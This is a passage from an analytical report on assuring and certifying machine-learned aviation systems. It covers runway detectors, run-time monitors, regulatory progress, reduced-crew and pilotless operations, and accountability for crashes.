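Some researchers were less pessimistic about lower reliability targets. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that reliability can be justified scientifically, but only at "relatively modest" levels. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing for the 300,000 hours needed to support the limit for a major failure is expensive but possible. Testing can therefore provide much of the evidence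 for a learned component up to that level of severity, but manufacturers need some other kind of evidence for more severe failures.

### What simulation can contribute

Simulators seem to make it practical to test a learned flight system for billions of hours. If 1,000 computers each run a flight simulation at 100 times normal speed, they complete three billion simulated hours in under three and a half years.

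Those hours are evidence only about conditions the simulator reproduces. Suppose glare from a wet runway blinds the camera once in a million landings, and the simulator doesn't reproduce that kind of reflection. The detector could then work perfectly in a billion simulated landings and still have the fault. The calculated failure rate would be extremely low, but it would apply only to landings without that glare. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS had a similar flaw, because it left out most of the alarms that a false sensor reading would set off.

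Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving there are none. Engineers can search for the worst combination of low sun, crosswind and faded runway markings, which might take decades to encounter in flight, and then recreate it with a real camera to check that the failure isn't a quirk of the graphics. They can also simulate flights that a real aircraft has already made and compare the runway detector's errors on the simulated and real images. If the errors are much larger on the real images, the simulated hours are weak evidence of safety.

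### Taking a runway detector through learning assurance

Since testing alone can't establish safety, regulators want evidence about how engineers built the network as well as how it performs. This evidence, called learning assurance, covers data, training and testing, and supports the claim that a learned component performs its intended function.

EASA and Daedalean, the Swiss company behind PilotEye, developed a version of learning assurance in two joint reports in 2020 and 2021. Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V, with requirements leading down to the code on one side and tests leading back up on the other. Learning assurance adds a second V in the middle for the data and the training, so the diagram becomes a W.

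*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a year-long project in which Daedalean and the FAA tried the process on a camera-based landing system. A neural network estimates where the runway is in the image, a conventional program converts this into the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the result over time. Suppose a company wants to adapt such a detector for emergency landings.

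A safety case first has to define the operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which the detector is meant to work and has been shown to work. The domain might cover paved runways at least 3,000 feet long, in daylight, with visibility of at least five kilometres. Narrow limits make testing easier, but they also rule out many of the emergencies the detector is meant for, such as a pilot losing consciousness at night or in fog. The aircraft must also detect when it has left the domain, so a limit such as "no heavy glare" is useless unless something on board measures glare.

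The data must then cover that domain. Four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, three runway surfaces, three kinds of surroundings and ten ranges of distance already make 1,800 combinations. At 100 images each, the company needs 180,000 images, and some combinations will be hard to find. People have to mark the runway in each image, and someone else should check the marks, because the network will learn any mistakes in them. Balduzzi and colleagues used synthetic runway images alongside real ones and measured how well their data covered the possible positions of the aircraft.

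Before training starts, engineers set some airports aside for the final test. If they divided the data by image instead of by airport, pictures of the same runway could appear in both the training and test sets. The network might then pass the test by recognising a familiar hangar. Once training ends, they freeze the network and record the exact data and settings that produced it. A 2024 NASA report on the evidence needed for learned components also focuses on networks that stay fixed after training.

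The test on unseen airports provides less evidence than its number of images suggests, because consecutive frames look almost identical and a shadow that causes an error in one frame will cause one in the next. At 20 frames a second, a three-minute approach produces 3,600 images, so 50 approaches produce 180,000. If the network made no serious errors and each image counted as a separate case, the bound of 3 ÷ *n* would be one error in 60,000 images. But if an error tends to last for most of an approach, the test effectively contains only 50 cases, and the network could still fail on about 6% of approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measured how long errors persisted.

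The team also tested the system in a Cessna 182 over Florida in March 2021, with FAA researchers present. It made 18 approaches on two flights, some in deliberately difficult conditions. According to the report, the system performed well and the team understood the failures. These tests are useful engineering evidence, but 18 approaches are too few to show that the system is reliable. Even if all 18 had succeeded, the results would have been consistent with a failure rate of about 15%.

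Robustness tests show whether small changes to an image cause large changes in the network's position estimate. Engineers can add blur, dirt on the lens or a shadow across the runway, then measure how far the estimate moves. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred one square of each image at a time to see which parts the network relied on. If blurring a clump of trees moves the estimate more than blurring the runway does, the network has learned to rely on the wrong part of the scene. The researchers also built a check for images unlike those in the training data, and they give examples that it missed.

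The work continues once the detector is in service, because runways get new markings and cameras age. EASA suggests that authorities ask how the company will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and cyber threats after deployment. An emergency detector may go years without a real emergency, but the company could run it silently during ordinary landings and compare its estimates with GPS. If 2,500 aircraft each made 100 such landings a year, a year without a serious error would support a failure rate of about one in 83,000 landings. That would be far more evidence than any flight-test programme could collect, though it would come mostly from airports and weather that a healthy pilot had chosen.

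### Adding a run-time monitor

A run-time monitor is a simpler, separately verified system that checks a complex one during operation and replaces its output when a safety limit is threatened. Engineers must prove that the monitor detects when the aircraft is about to leave a safe region and that a backup can keep it inside, but they don't need to prove that the learned system is always right.

For the runway detector, the monitor could store a map of the approved approach path. If the detector steers the aircraft too far to one side or too low, the monitor disconnects it and commands a climb. Engineers can write both functions as ordinary rules and certify them under DO-178C. The monitor has to act while there is still enough height to recover:

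*lowest safe switching height = (descent rate × detection delay) + height lost in recovery + safety margin*

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 10 feet per second and the monitor takes one second to react. The aircraft loses 10 feet in that second and another 20 feet before it starts to climb. If the designers want a margin of 50 feet, the monitor must act at 80 feet or above. Below that height, it can't guarantee a safe climb, so either the network has to be right or something else has to guide the aircraft for the last few seconds.

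Within these limits, the guarantee holds for any output from the network, including those nobody thought to test. It still holds after retraining, as long as the aircraft and the limits stay the same. But it depends on several conditions that an emergency could easily break.

The monitor needs a source of the aircraft's position that doesn't rely on the network. GPS can provide this, but the detector is most valuable when GPS has failed. Inertial sensors, which work out position by adding up the aircraft's movements, can fill in for a while, though their errors grow with time. A second camera wouldn't help much if cloud blocked the view from both.

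The backup also has to be safe. A climb gives a working aircraft another chance to land, but an aircraft that is out of fuel can't climb, and there may be no better backup than following the network's output. Autoland currently never abandons a landing, so designers would first have to add that ability. They would also have to avoid making the monitor too sensitive. If it rejected one good approach in 20, some aircraft would circle while a passenger's or pilot's heart attack went untreated.

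Finally, a monitor enforces only limits that somebody can state and measure.

| Learned function | What a monitor can enforce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the runway | The aircraft stays near the mapped approach path | Whether a vehicle is standing on the runway |
| Flying the aircraft | Bank, speed and descent stay within limits | Whether the aircraft is going to a sensible place |
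| Choosing an airport | The runway is long enough and the fuel will last | Which acceptable airport gives the people on board the best chance |
| Judging whether the pilot is fit | The system gives a warning and waits before taking over | Whether the pilot is really incapacitated |

A learned system can fly safely and still choose the wrong airport. Suppose one airport is ten minutes away and close to a hospital, while another is 40 minutes away with a longer runway, and both pass every check. If a network picks the distant one for a pilot who has had a stroke, the pilot may die even though the aircraft stays within its limits. For this task, a written scoring rule like Autoland's seems better than a learned one. It can also choose badly, but an investigator can see which weight caused the choice, and Garmin can change that weight.

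The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assessed methods of reducing risk, including run-time assurance and plans for handling failures. It still concluded that assurance and certification must advance significantly before learned systems can safely be used in safety-critical systems.

### What regulators have written so far

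The FAA and EASA have published a good deal about learned systems, but little of it is binding. A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a draft that the public can comment on before EASA settles the text. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes where the European proposals stood on 10 September 2026. *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE standards group, gives the latest target for the industry standard.

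| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General requirements on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March; EASA has yet to publish its responses |
| EASA's second proposal | How those requirements will apply to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026, but still to come in September |
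| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic | Draft guidance from 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| FAA's roadmap | Principles and priorities for assuring AI | First version, from 2024 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development and assurance of systems that contain machine learning | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

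EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the AI Act and wants it to support later rules for other parts of aviation. Its present scope matches Levels 1 and 2. An emergency system with a learned detector would be Level 3, which appears only in the draft Concept Paper. A manufacturer could discuss such a system with EASA today but has no settled requirements to design to.

Companies can begin certification work before the rules are finished. EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one unusual design. But each applicant has to negotiate, and a competitor can't be sure of getting the same terms.

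The FAA's AI roadmap gives no dates for any milestone, whereas EASA's anticipated fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). One of the FAA's seven guiding principles is to work with existing civil aviation processes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Autonomy Global describes the resulting approach as incremental, with the FAA learning from one concrete application at a time. That caution suits a technology without an agreed method of assurance, but the first applicants will have to spend a long time helping the regulator learn.

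ARP6983/ED-324 is supposed to supply the missing method. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it through a joint committee they set up in 2019. Their first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and they have since moved the publication target from June to the end of 2026. The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service. That would include a runway detector trained on marked photographs, but not the aerobatic software from Turkish Aerospace, which learned by practising. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in mid-2027 of what reinforcement learning would need.

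The first issue also stops at level C, which corresponds to major failures. Manufacturers can't use it for a learned component whose mistakes could directly cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure. The limit is sensible because testing becomes impractical at roughly the same point. It also gives designers a reason to add monitors. Aviation's general rules for developing systems sometimes allow a lower assurance level for one part if a second, independent part protects the aircraft from the first part's errors. A level A monitor might therefore make a level C network acceptable, but only if the two are independent.

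### Has any learned system been certified?

No regulator appears to have certified a learned flight system for a safety-critical job in civil aircraft. AOPA, the American pilots' association, reported in October 2025 that none had, and neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced such a certification in the following year. ACAS X complicates this slightly, because machine learning contributed to the risk models in its standards.

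The closest candidate is PilotEye, whose cameras look for aircraft, gliders and drones that may not be broadcasting their position. Its history shows how slow the approval process is. *Behind the Scenes*, the developers' account in Future Transport News, says the avionics company Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021. Daedalean says that the FAA and EASA published papers in April 2022 on how they would handle the neural network. By June 2025, the regulators had completed two of four audits, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) said approval was expected by the end of that year. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, has mentioned early 2026 as a possible date, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

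The first AI system to be certified might be one that warns of a runway overrun. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected such a system to be certified before one that detects traffic.

Both products only warn the pilot. AIN reports that Daedalean's is meant to meet level C, which covers failures of moderate severity. Its approval would show that learning assurance can satisfy two regulators at that level, with a pilot still looking out of the window. It would be little evidence that a network could land the aircraft safely.

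### "The pilot will catch it"

Most plans for learned cockpit systems rely on a human to reject their mistakes. Kairós Aeroespacial makes an AI system that helps crews compare their options, and AVweb quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker." EASA's Level 1 and Level 2 are built on the same idea. The safety of this approach depends on how often pilots catch the system's mistakes.

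Suppose a landing aid gives dangerously wrong guidance at a rate *r*, and every uncaught error causes a crash. If the acceptable crash rate is *L*, the pilot must catch at least this share of the errors:

*required catch rate = 1 − (L ÷ r)*

If *L* is one in a billion flight hours and the aid goes wrong once in 100,000 hours, the usual limit for a major failure, the pilot has to catch 99.99% of the errors. If the aid goes wrong once in 1,000 hours, the pilot has to catch 99.9999%.

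Nobody appears to have measured how often pilots catch the errors of a learned landing system. The evidence from other faults is discouraging. In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues, every pilot noticed the lagging altimeter, yet most still strayed from their altitude. The test was harsh, but the result was so far below 99.99% that better conditions could not account for the difference.

A manufacturer couldn't easily prove such a high catch rate. By the same 3 ÷ *n* rule, it would need 30,000 surprise tests in which no pilot missed the error. If it tested 16 pilots and all caught the error, the true miss rate could still be about 17%.

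The rate at which pilots catch errors also changes with the system because, as Bainbridge argued, people watch a reliable machine less carefully. Suppose engineers make the landing aid ten times more reliable, and pilots who rarely see it fail go from missing one error in 100 to missing one in 20. The number of uncaught errors then falls only by half. An assessor who used the old catch rate would calculate a tenfold improvement.

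Pilots need the guidance most in fog, when they have little to check it against. On a clear day, when they hardly need it, they can see the runway and notice at once that the guidance is pointing at a taxiway. Trials in good weather would therefore overstate how well pilots catch errors in fog. Designers could give pilots a separate source to compare, such as a radio landing beam, though an airport with a good beam may not need the camera.

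An incapacitated pilot can't catch any of the system's errors. Balduzzi and colleagues treated pilot assistance and full autonomy as different levels of criticality for their landing system. In the autonomous version, wrong guidance that a pilot would probably reject goes straight to the controls. Evidence collected with healthy pilots can show how accurate the network was, but the company has to count every rescue by a pilot as a failure.

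The better argument for an emergency system, as for Autoland, is that the alternative is worse. If lone pilots become incapacitated once per million flight hours and the system fails on 1% of its landings, accidents from incapacitation fall from one per million hours to one per 100 million. The argument holds only if the system stays off when the pilot is healthy. If it also took over from healthy pilots once per 100,000 hours and they let it land, its failures would cause one accident per 10 million hours, ten times the rate remaining from real emergencies. The manufacturer would then need good evidence that healthy pilots cancel unwanted takeovers, so the safety case would again depend on the catch rate.

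## Could passengers be carried with one pilot or none?

Passengers already fly with one pilot, but only in small aircraft. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, but allow one in some turboprops. American airline rules also require at least two. In China, two companies have permission to carry paying passengers in a small aircraft with no pilot. It is harder to say whether an airliner with hundreds of people on board could fly with fewer than two pilots.

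In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one pilot flies the whole trip. Regulators deliberately treat large and small aircraft differently. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) explain in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that one pilot is acceptable in a small aircraft partly because an accident would kill fewer people. An airliner can carry 10 to 100 times as many people.

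### What the second pilot does

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other handles the radio, reads the checklists and monitors the first. If the pilot flying selects 13,000 feet after a controller has said 12,000, the other pilot should notice. If one pilot collapses, the other lands the aircraft. An emergency landing system such as Garmin Autoland replaces only part of what the second pilot does.

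| The second pilot's job | What an emergency landing system does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Share the work | Flies, navigates and broadcasts its plan once it has taken over | Helping a healthy pilot with a system failure or a sick passenger |
| Catch errors | Nothing, unless the errors are bad enough to trigger a takeover | Questioning a wrong airport, altitude or diagnosis |
| Cover incapacitation | Lands the aircraft if somebody presses the button or the system detects the problem | Noticing confusion or drowsiness, and acting at once during take-off |

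Autoland's two-minute wait for an inactive pilot is tolerable in the cruise but far too slow just after take-off. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a single-pilot airliner would have to detect the pilot's collapse almost instantly. It might then have to abandon or complete the take-off, choose an airport and land by itself. An aircraft that can do this can fly without a pilot, so the one on board would be there to make decisions nobody had foreseen, possibly after hours with little to do.

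American accident data from 1980 to 1989, which the same researchers cite, suggest how much the second pilot matters. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of incapacitation and 32 deaths, all of them in aircraft with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The data probably exaggerate the contrast, because accident records are likely to miss charter pilots who felt ill and landed in time. The 51 safe landings are still good evidence for a second pilot.

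### One pilot in the cruise

Manufacturers have proposed a smaller step first, called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but one could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval between 2019 and 2022.

European pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under eMCO, one pilot would be alone for two hours or more. This would save airlines nothing on a two-hour flight, but very long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns to rest. If two pilots could cover such a flight by sleeping during the cruise, the airline would save the cost of the others. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, argues that the real aim of eMCO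 is to stretch the limits on pilots' working hours.

EASA commissioned a study on whether one pilot during cruise could be as safe as two. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR led the study, and its German counterpart, DLR, took part. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator trials.

In the first trial, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit and the co-pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. When the co-pilot called for help, the captain returned about two minutes later but was supposed to only observe for the first 15 minutes. This delay allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess people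 feel after waking, although the captains hadn't been asleep.

Most of the co-pilots coped. With the sick passenger, their median rating for mental demand while alone was 3 out of 10. The hydraulic failure was harder, and three of the nine rated its mental demand at 8 or more. One said it would have been very hard without the autopilot.

The errors are more worrying than the workload. One co-pilot decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. He discovered the mistake only when he explained his decision to the returning captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and a warning alerted him.

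Crews also made mistakes when both pilots were present. In another crew, the returning captain was the first to choose Lisbon. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, concluded that they needed a longer runway and flew on to London, which added about an hour to the flight despite an alert to land as soon as possible. The researchers couldn't tell whether these crews had left out reverse thrust on purpose. No crew flew the scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the trial can't show how many of the errors came from flying alone.

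The study does show that pilots may not follow the procedures that eMCO depends on. Five of the nine co-pilots didn't call the captain until a doctor asked for an immediate diversion. Almost all the pilots mentioned peer pressure: they might hesitate to wake a colleague, especially a captain, for what could turn out to be nothing. During the hydraulic failure, six of the captains began to help before their 15-minute wait was over. If a manufacturer's safety case assumes that co-pilots will call promptly and captains will wait, it will be wrong on many flights.

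### Tired, asleep or just awake

The second trial involved real sleep. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had five crews come to an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning. In two crews, the co-pilot had the full two and a half hours off and slept for 99 minutes on average. In the other three, the destination airport closed, so the captain had to wake the co-pilot after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

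The crews with a newly woken co-pilot dealt with the fire as quickly as the others. But one of the three woken co-pilots didn't feel fit to act, so his captain did both jobs. The researchers had hoped to test ten crews twice each but struggled to recruit them. They had only five, so the similar speeds are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. Earlier studies suggest it can last up to 35 minutes.

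Four of the five crews also reported high fatigue while the captain was alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Captains reported more boredom during that period than before or after it.

Pilots in ordinary two-person crews get tired too. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8% of 7,200 pilots had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association published the survey, and exhausted pilots may have been more likely to answer it, so the true share could be lower. A pilot who nods off for a few seconds is much less dangerous if a colleague is awake in the next seat, though Airbus could fairly reply that longer rest in flight would help reduce fatigue.

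### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) bring the results together in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* and say that a system monitoring a lone pilot would have to detect subtle incapacitation at least as quickly as a human colleague does. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with an average of 90 seconds.

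No single instrument can yet detect whether a pilot is incapacitated. A pilot in the cruise may have no reason to touch anything for a long time, so inactivity is weak evidence of incapacitation. A camera can measure drooping eyelids, but sunglasses or poor light may prevent this, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. If cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and a quick visit might not reveal confusion. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

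Sudden and complete incapacitation is rare, at about one case in a million flight hours for pilots aged 55 to 65. Pilots in the project's survey noticed milder, subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, or 2,000 times as often. That figure relies on memory and probably includes a lot of ordinary tiredness. Even so, an emergency landing system designed for an unconscious pilot would not help in most of these cases.

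During eMCO, the lone pilot has to stay strapped in because of possible turbulence, but healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, and some medical conditions make the need more urgent. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what has happened and put on a mask. eMCO would also routinely leave one pilot alone behind a locked door, the situation that made the Germanwings crash possible.

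Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots. They found no adequate replacement for cross-checking, in which pilots check each other's actions and decisions. Manufacturers hadn't given them details of the systems they plan to install, so the conclusion applies to existing cockpits, not every possible design. They also expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

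### What regulators did next

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 in January 2025, five months before the study's final report came out. Its earlier plan was to write rules allowing eMCO. The new plan covers only "smart cockpit" technology, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, which relays a report by Politico. EASA now says that such technology must first be shown to improve safety on normal flights with two pilots.

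That is the right order, because the machine's results can be checked against what the second pilot notices. Suppose 1,000 airliners each fly 4,000 hours a year with an incapacitation monitor running silently. At the rates above, there would be only a handful of sudden collapses a year, but about 8,000 milder cases that a colleague noticed. The manufacturer could quickly learn how many of the milder cases the monitor missed and how often it raised a false alarm, but would need much longer to learn how well it detects a sudden collapse.

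The delay has affected manufacturers. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may remain at the research stage for years.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, discussed reduced crews at its 2022 assembly. Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab* reports that the German pilots' union and the international federation of pilots' associations objected. ICAO does not appear to have adopted a standard for single-pilot airliners since then.

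### Three routes to fewer pilots

Other companies are starting with smaller aircraft, and they differ mainly in where they put the human.

Merlin, an American company, fits its system into existing aircraft and keeps a pilot on board. A CNN reporter flew in Merlin's Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, for *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026). The system processed spoken instructions from a mock air traffic controller, answered by radio in a synthetic voice and flew the aircraft down to the runway. When it proposed a new course, the test pilot said "authorize" and the aircraft turned. The system processes speech with a language-processing model, which is almost certainly a learned component. Merlin says it has made hundreds of test flights, but it is still working towards FAA certification. It also has a contract worth more than $100 million to bring the technology to the US Air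 Force's C-130 cargo aircraft.

Reliable Robotics, another American company, wants to move the pilot to the ground, starting with cargo flights. In 2023 it flew a Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised from about 50 miles away. Its system automates taxiing, take-off and landing. Cargo is a sensible first step because nobody would be on board if the system failed, though a crash could still kill people on the ground or in other aircraft.

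Some air taxis are designed to carry passengers with no pilot on board. China certified the design of EHang's two-seat EH216-S in 2023 and gave two operators permission for commercial passenger flights in March 2025, starting with sightseeing. Staff at a ground centre monitor the aircraft, and the passengers have no flight controls. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, first flew its four-seat Generation 6 air taxi in December 2025 and still needs FAA certification before it can carry paying passengers. Wisk describes its decision-making software as logic-driven and procedural, so a pilotless aircraft need not rely on machine learning to make its decisions.

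| Company | Who supervises | Aircraft per person | What has to happen if the data link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | A pilot on board | One | The pilot continues the flight and can take the controls |
| Reliable Robotics | A remote pilot | One in the 2023 demonstration | The aircraft follows a plan already stored on board and lands |
| EHang | Staff at a ground centre | No clear public limit | The aircraft finishes its route or lands at another prepared site |
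| Wisk | A remote supervisor | Up to three planned | The aircraft continues or diverts by itself, then lands |

The last column describes what any safe design without a pilot on board would need. A lost link must not cause a crash, so the aircraft must be able to finish the flight alone. But while the link is down, nobody can correct a bad decision. Designers can prepare an air taxi for most situations on a fixed ten-minute route over a river, but an airliner six hours from its destination may meet a storm, a closed airport and a sick passenger. Rutten and colleagues list the security and reliability of the link among the main unsolved problems. The German pilots' union argued in 2022 that data links were too slow and too vulnerable to attack for airline use.

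### From flying to supervising

A remote supervisor saves money only if they look after several aircraft. Rutten and colleagues reject giving every single-pilot airliner its own ground operator, because the airline would still employ two pilots, who would find it harder to talk to each other.

Sharing a supervisor creates a new problem when two aircraft need help at once. Let *q* be the share of the time that each aircraft needs the supervisor's full attention, and *N* the number of aircraft. If their problems are independent, the chance that at least two need help at the same moment is:

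*P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ − Nq(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹*

With an invented value of 2% for *q*, this is about 0.12% for three aircraft and 1.6% for ten, so conflicts become about 14 times as likely when the number of aircraft slightly more than triples. The problems often won't be independent, since one thunderstorm or network failure could affect every aircraft in the area. A company should therefore choose its ratio for the worst conditions it expects and keep spare supervisors ready.

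The job also changes. A pilot on board feels vibration, smells smoke and has followed the flight since the start, while a supervisor on the ground sees only what the sensors send. The supervisor may have only seconds to understand what is happening on an aircraft that has needed no attention for an hour. Bainbridge described this problem, and Rutten and colleagues say researchers still don't sufficiently understand how boredom followed by a sudden rise in workload would affect a ground operator.

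They also found no publication that set out a ground operator's training in detail. The evidence on pilots suggests where to begin. Casner's airline pilots were weakest at keeping track of the aircraft's position and diagnosing false readings, and a supervisor who can't fly by hand depends entirely on those skills. Training should therefore include:

- picking out the one aircraft in trouble when several alerts sound, and deciding which can wait
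- working out an aircraft's position, fuel and options from a cold start, against the clock
- diagnosing a fault when some of the data are false or late
- losing the link, predicting what the aircraft will do, and telling air traffic control
- handing over to the next shift while a problem is developing

Examiners should test all this without warning, near the end of a long, quiet shift and with the full number of aircraft. Supervisors would probably also benefit from some flying experience, but nobody appears to have shown how much.

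### Do humans cause 80% of accidents?

Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents, and that reducing it would be worthwhile. Figures of 70% to 80% are often cited in aviation, but they don't show that aircraft would be safer with fewer pilots.

One reason is that the human who made the error isn't always a pilot. Engineers, mechanics and controllers make mistakes too, and could still make them if aircraft had no pilots. Investigators also often find several causes for one accident. On the Lion Air flight, a design flaw created the emergency and the crew failed to contain it.

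The bigger problem is that accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. They include the Lion Air crash but not the previous day's flight, which another crew landed safely despite the same fault.

A fair comparison has to include both:

*accidents without pilots = accidents now − pilot-caused accidents avoided + rescues lost + new failures of automation or supervision*

Suppose there are ten accidents in 10 million flights, and pilots cause eight of them. Removing the pilots would prevent at most those eight. Flying would become more dangerous if, over the same number of flights, there were more than eight additional accidents that pilots would have prevented or that new kinds of failure caused.

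The number of rescues could easily be larger than that. A 2019 NASA report led by Jon Holbrook cites evidence that pilots deal with an equipment malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, which would be two million of the 10 million. Most of these faults are minor, and automation could handle many of them. But if only one in 250,000 would have ended in a crash without the pilots, removing them would cause eight crashes and cancel the whole benefit. Nobody has measured that fraction well. The 80% figure is therefore a poor reason to remove pilots, though it does support giving them better help, which Merlin says it is doing for now.

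### Pilot shortage or job protection?

The manufacturers' other main argument is that airlines won't find enough pilots. CNN cites Boeing's estimate that airlines will need more than 600,000 new pilots over the next two decades, or about 30,000 a year. Boeing sells aircraft, and its estimate is a forecast of demand, which would lead to a shortage only if training and pay failed to attract enough people. Cruise-only eMCO would do little to relieve a shortage, because every flight would still need two pilots for take-off and landing.

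Supporters also point out that airline crews have shrunk before. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a 1950s airliner carried a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, and technology has since replaced the last three. But those reductions all left two pilots who could check and take over from each other. Going from two to one removes that protection, so the earlier successes are weak evidence that the next step would be safe.

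The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as the manufacturers do in selling their products. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 79,000 North American pilots, told CNN that two well-trained and rested pilots will "always" be an airliner's most important safety feature. On present evidence he is right about the two pilots, but no study can show that this will always be true. The unions' objections about missing cross-checks and slow detection of pilot incapacitation are much better supported, because researchers working for the regulator reached similar conclusions.

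### Would anyone get on board?

EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals across Europe about the ethics of AI, presenting eight hypothetical uses. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. They worried about privacy, accountability, safety and the limits of AI's performance, and feared that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over their tasks. A strong majority wanted regulators to oversee AI closely.

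About two-thirds of the respondents rejected at least one of the eight uses. This makes them sound more opposed than they were, because each person had eight chances to object. If everyone had been equally likely to reject each use, and each decision had been independent, a rejection rate of about 13% per use would produce the same result. An average across the eight uses also doesn't measure what these professionals think of a pilotless airliner, and passengers may think differently.

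Passengers have been more sceptical. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and only 17% said they were likely to. The survey is old, and almost none of the respondents could have tried such a flight. EHang's sightseeing flights could provide better evidence, but their customers will have chosen a short pilotless ride, often for the novelty. A more useful test would offer ordinary travellers two otherwise identical flights, one with two pilots and one with fewer, and record how large a discount they wanted to choose the second.

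## Who is accountable when something goes wrong?

Responsibility for a crash involves four questions: who had authority over the flight, who pays for the harm, whom the state punishes, and who explains the cause and fixes it. Different bodies answer these questions and often name different people. The Germanwings co-pilot crashed the plane on purpose and died, so the state could not punish him. His employer's insurers paid the families, and the investigators wrote recommendations for other airlines.

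| Question | What decides it | Who usually has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who had authority? | Flight rules | The pilot in command |
| Who pays? | Treaties, contracts, and the law on negligence and defective products | The airline, then sometimes a manufacturer |
| Whom does the state punish? | Criminal law and licensing rules | A person or company proved to be at fault, and often nobody |
| Who explains and fixes the cause? | Rules on accident investigation and safety oversight | Investigators explain; manufacturers, operators and regulators make the changes |

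### The pilot keeps the final authority

Under the American rule, 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). The pilot may break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

Airlines share some of this responsibility. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the captain commands the aircraft and crew during the flight and is responsible for the safety of everyone on board. The regulations make the airline responsible for operational control, which covers decisions to start, continue or end a flight.

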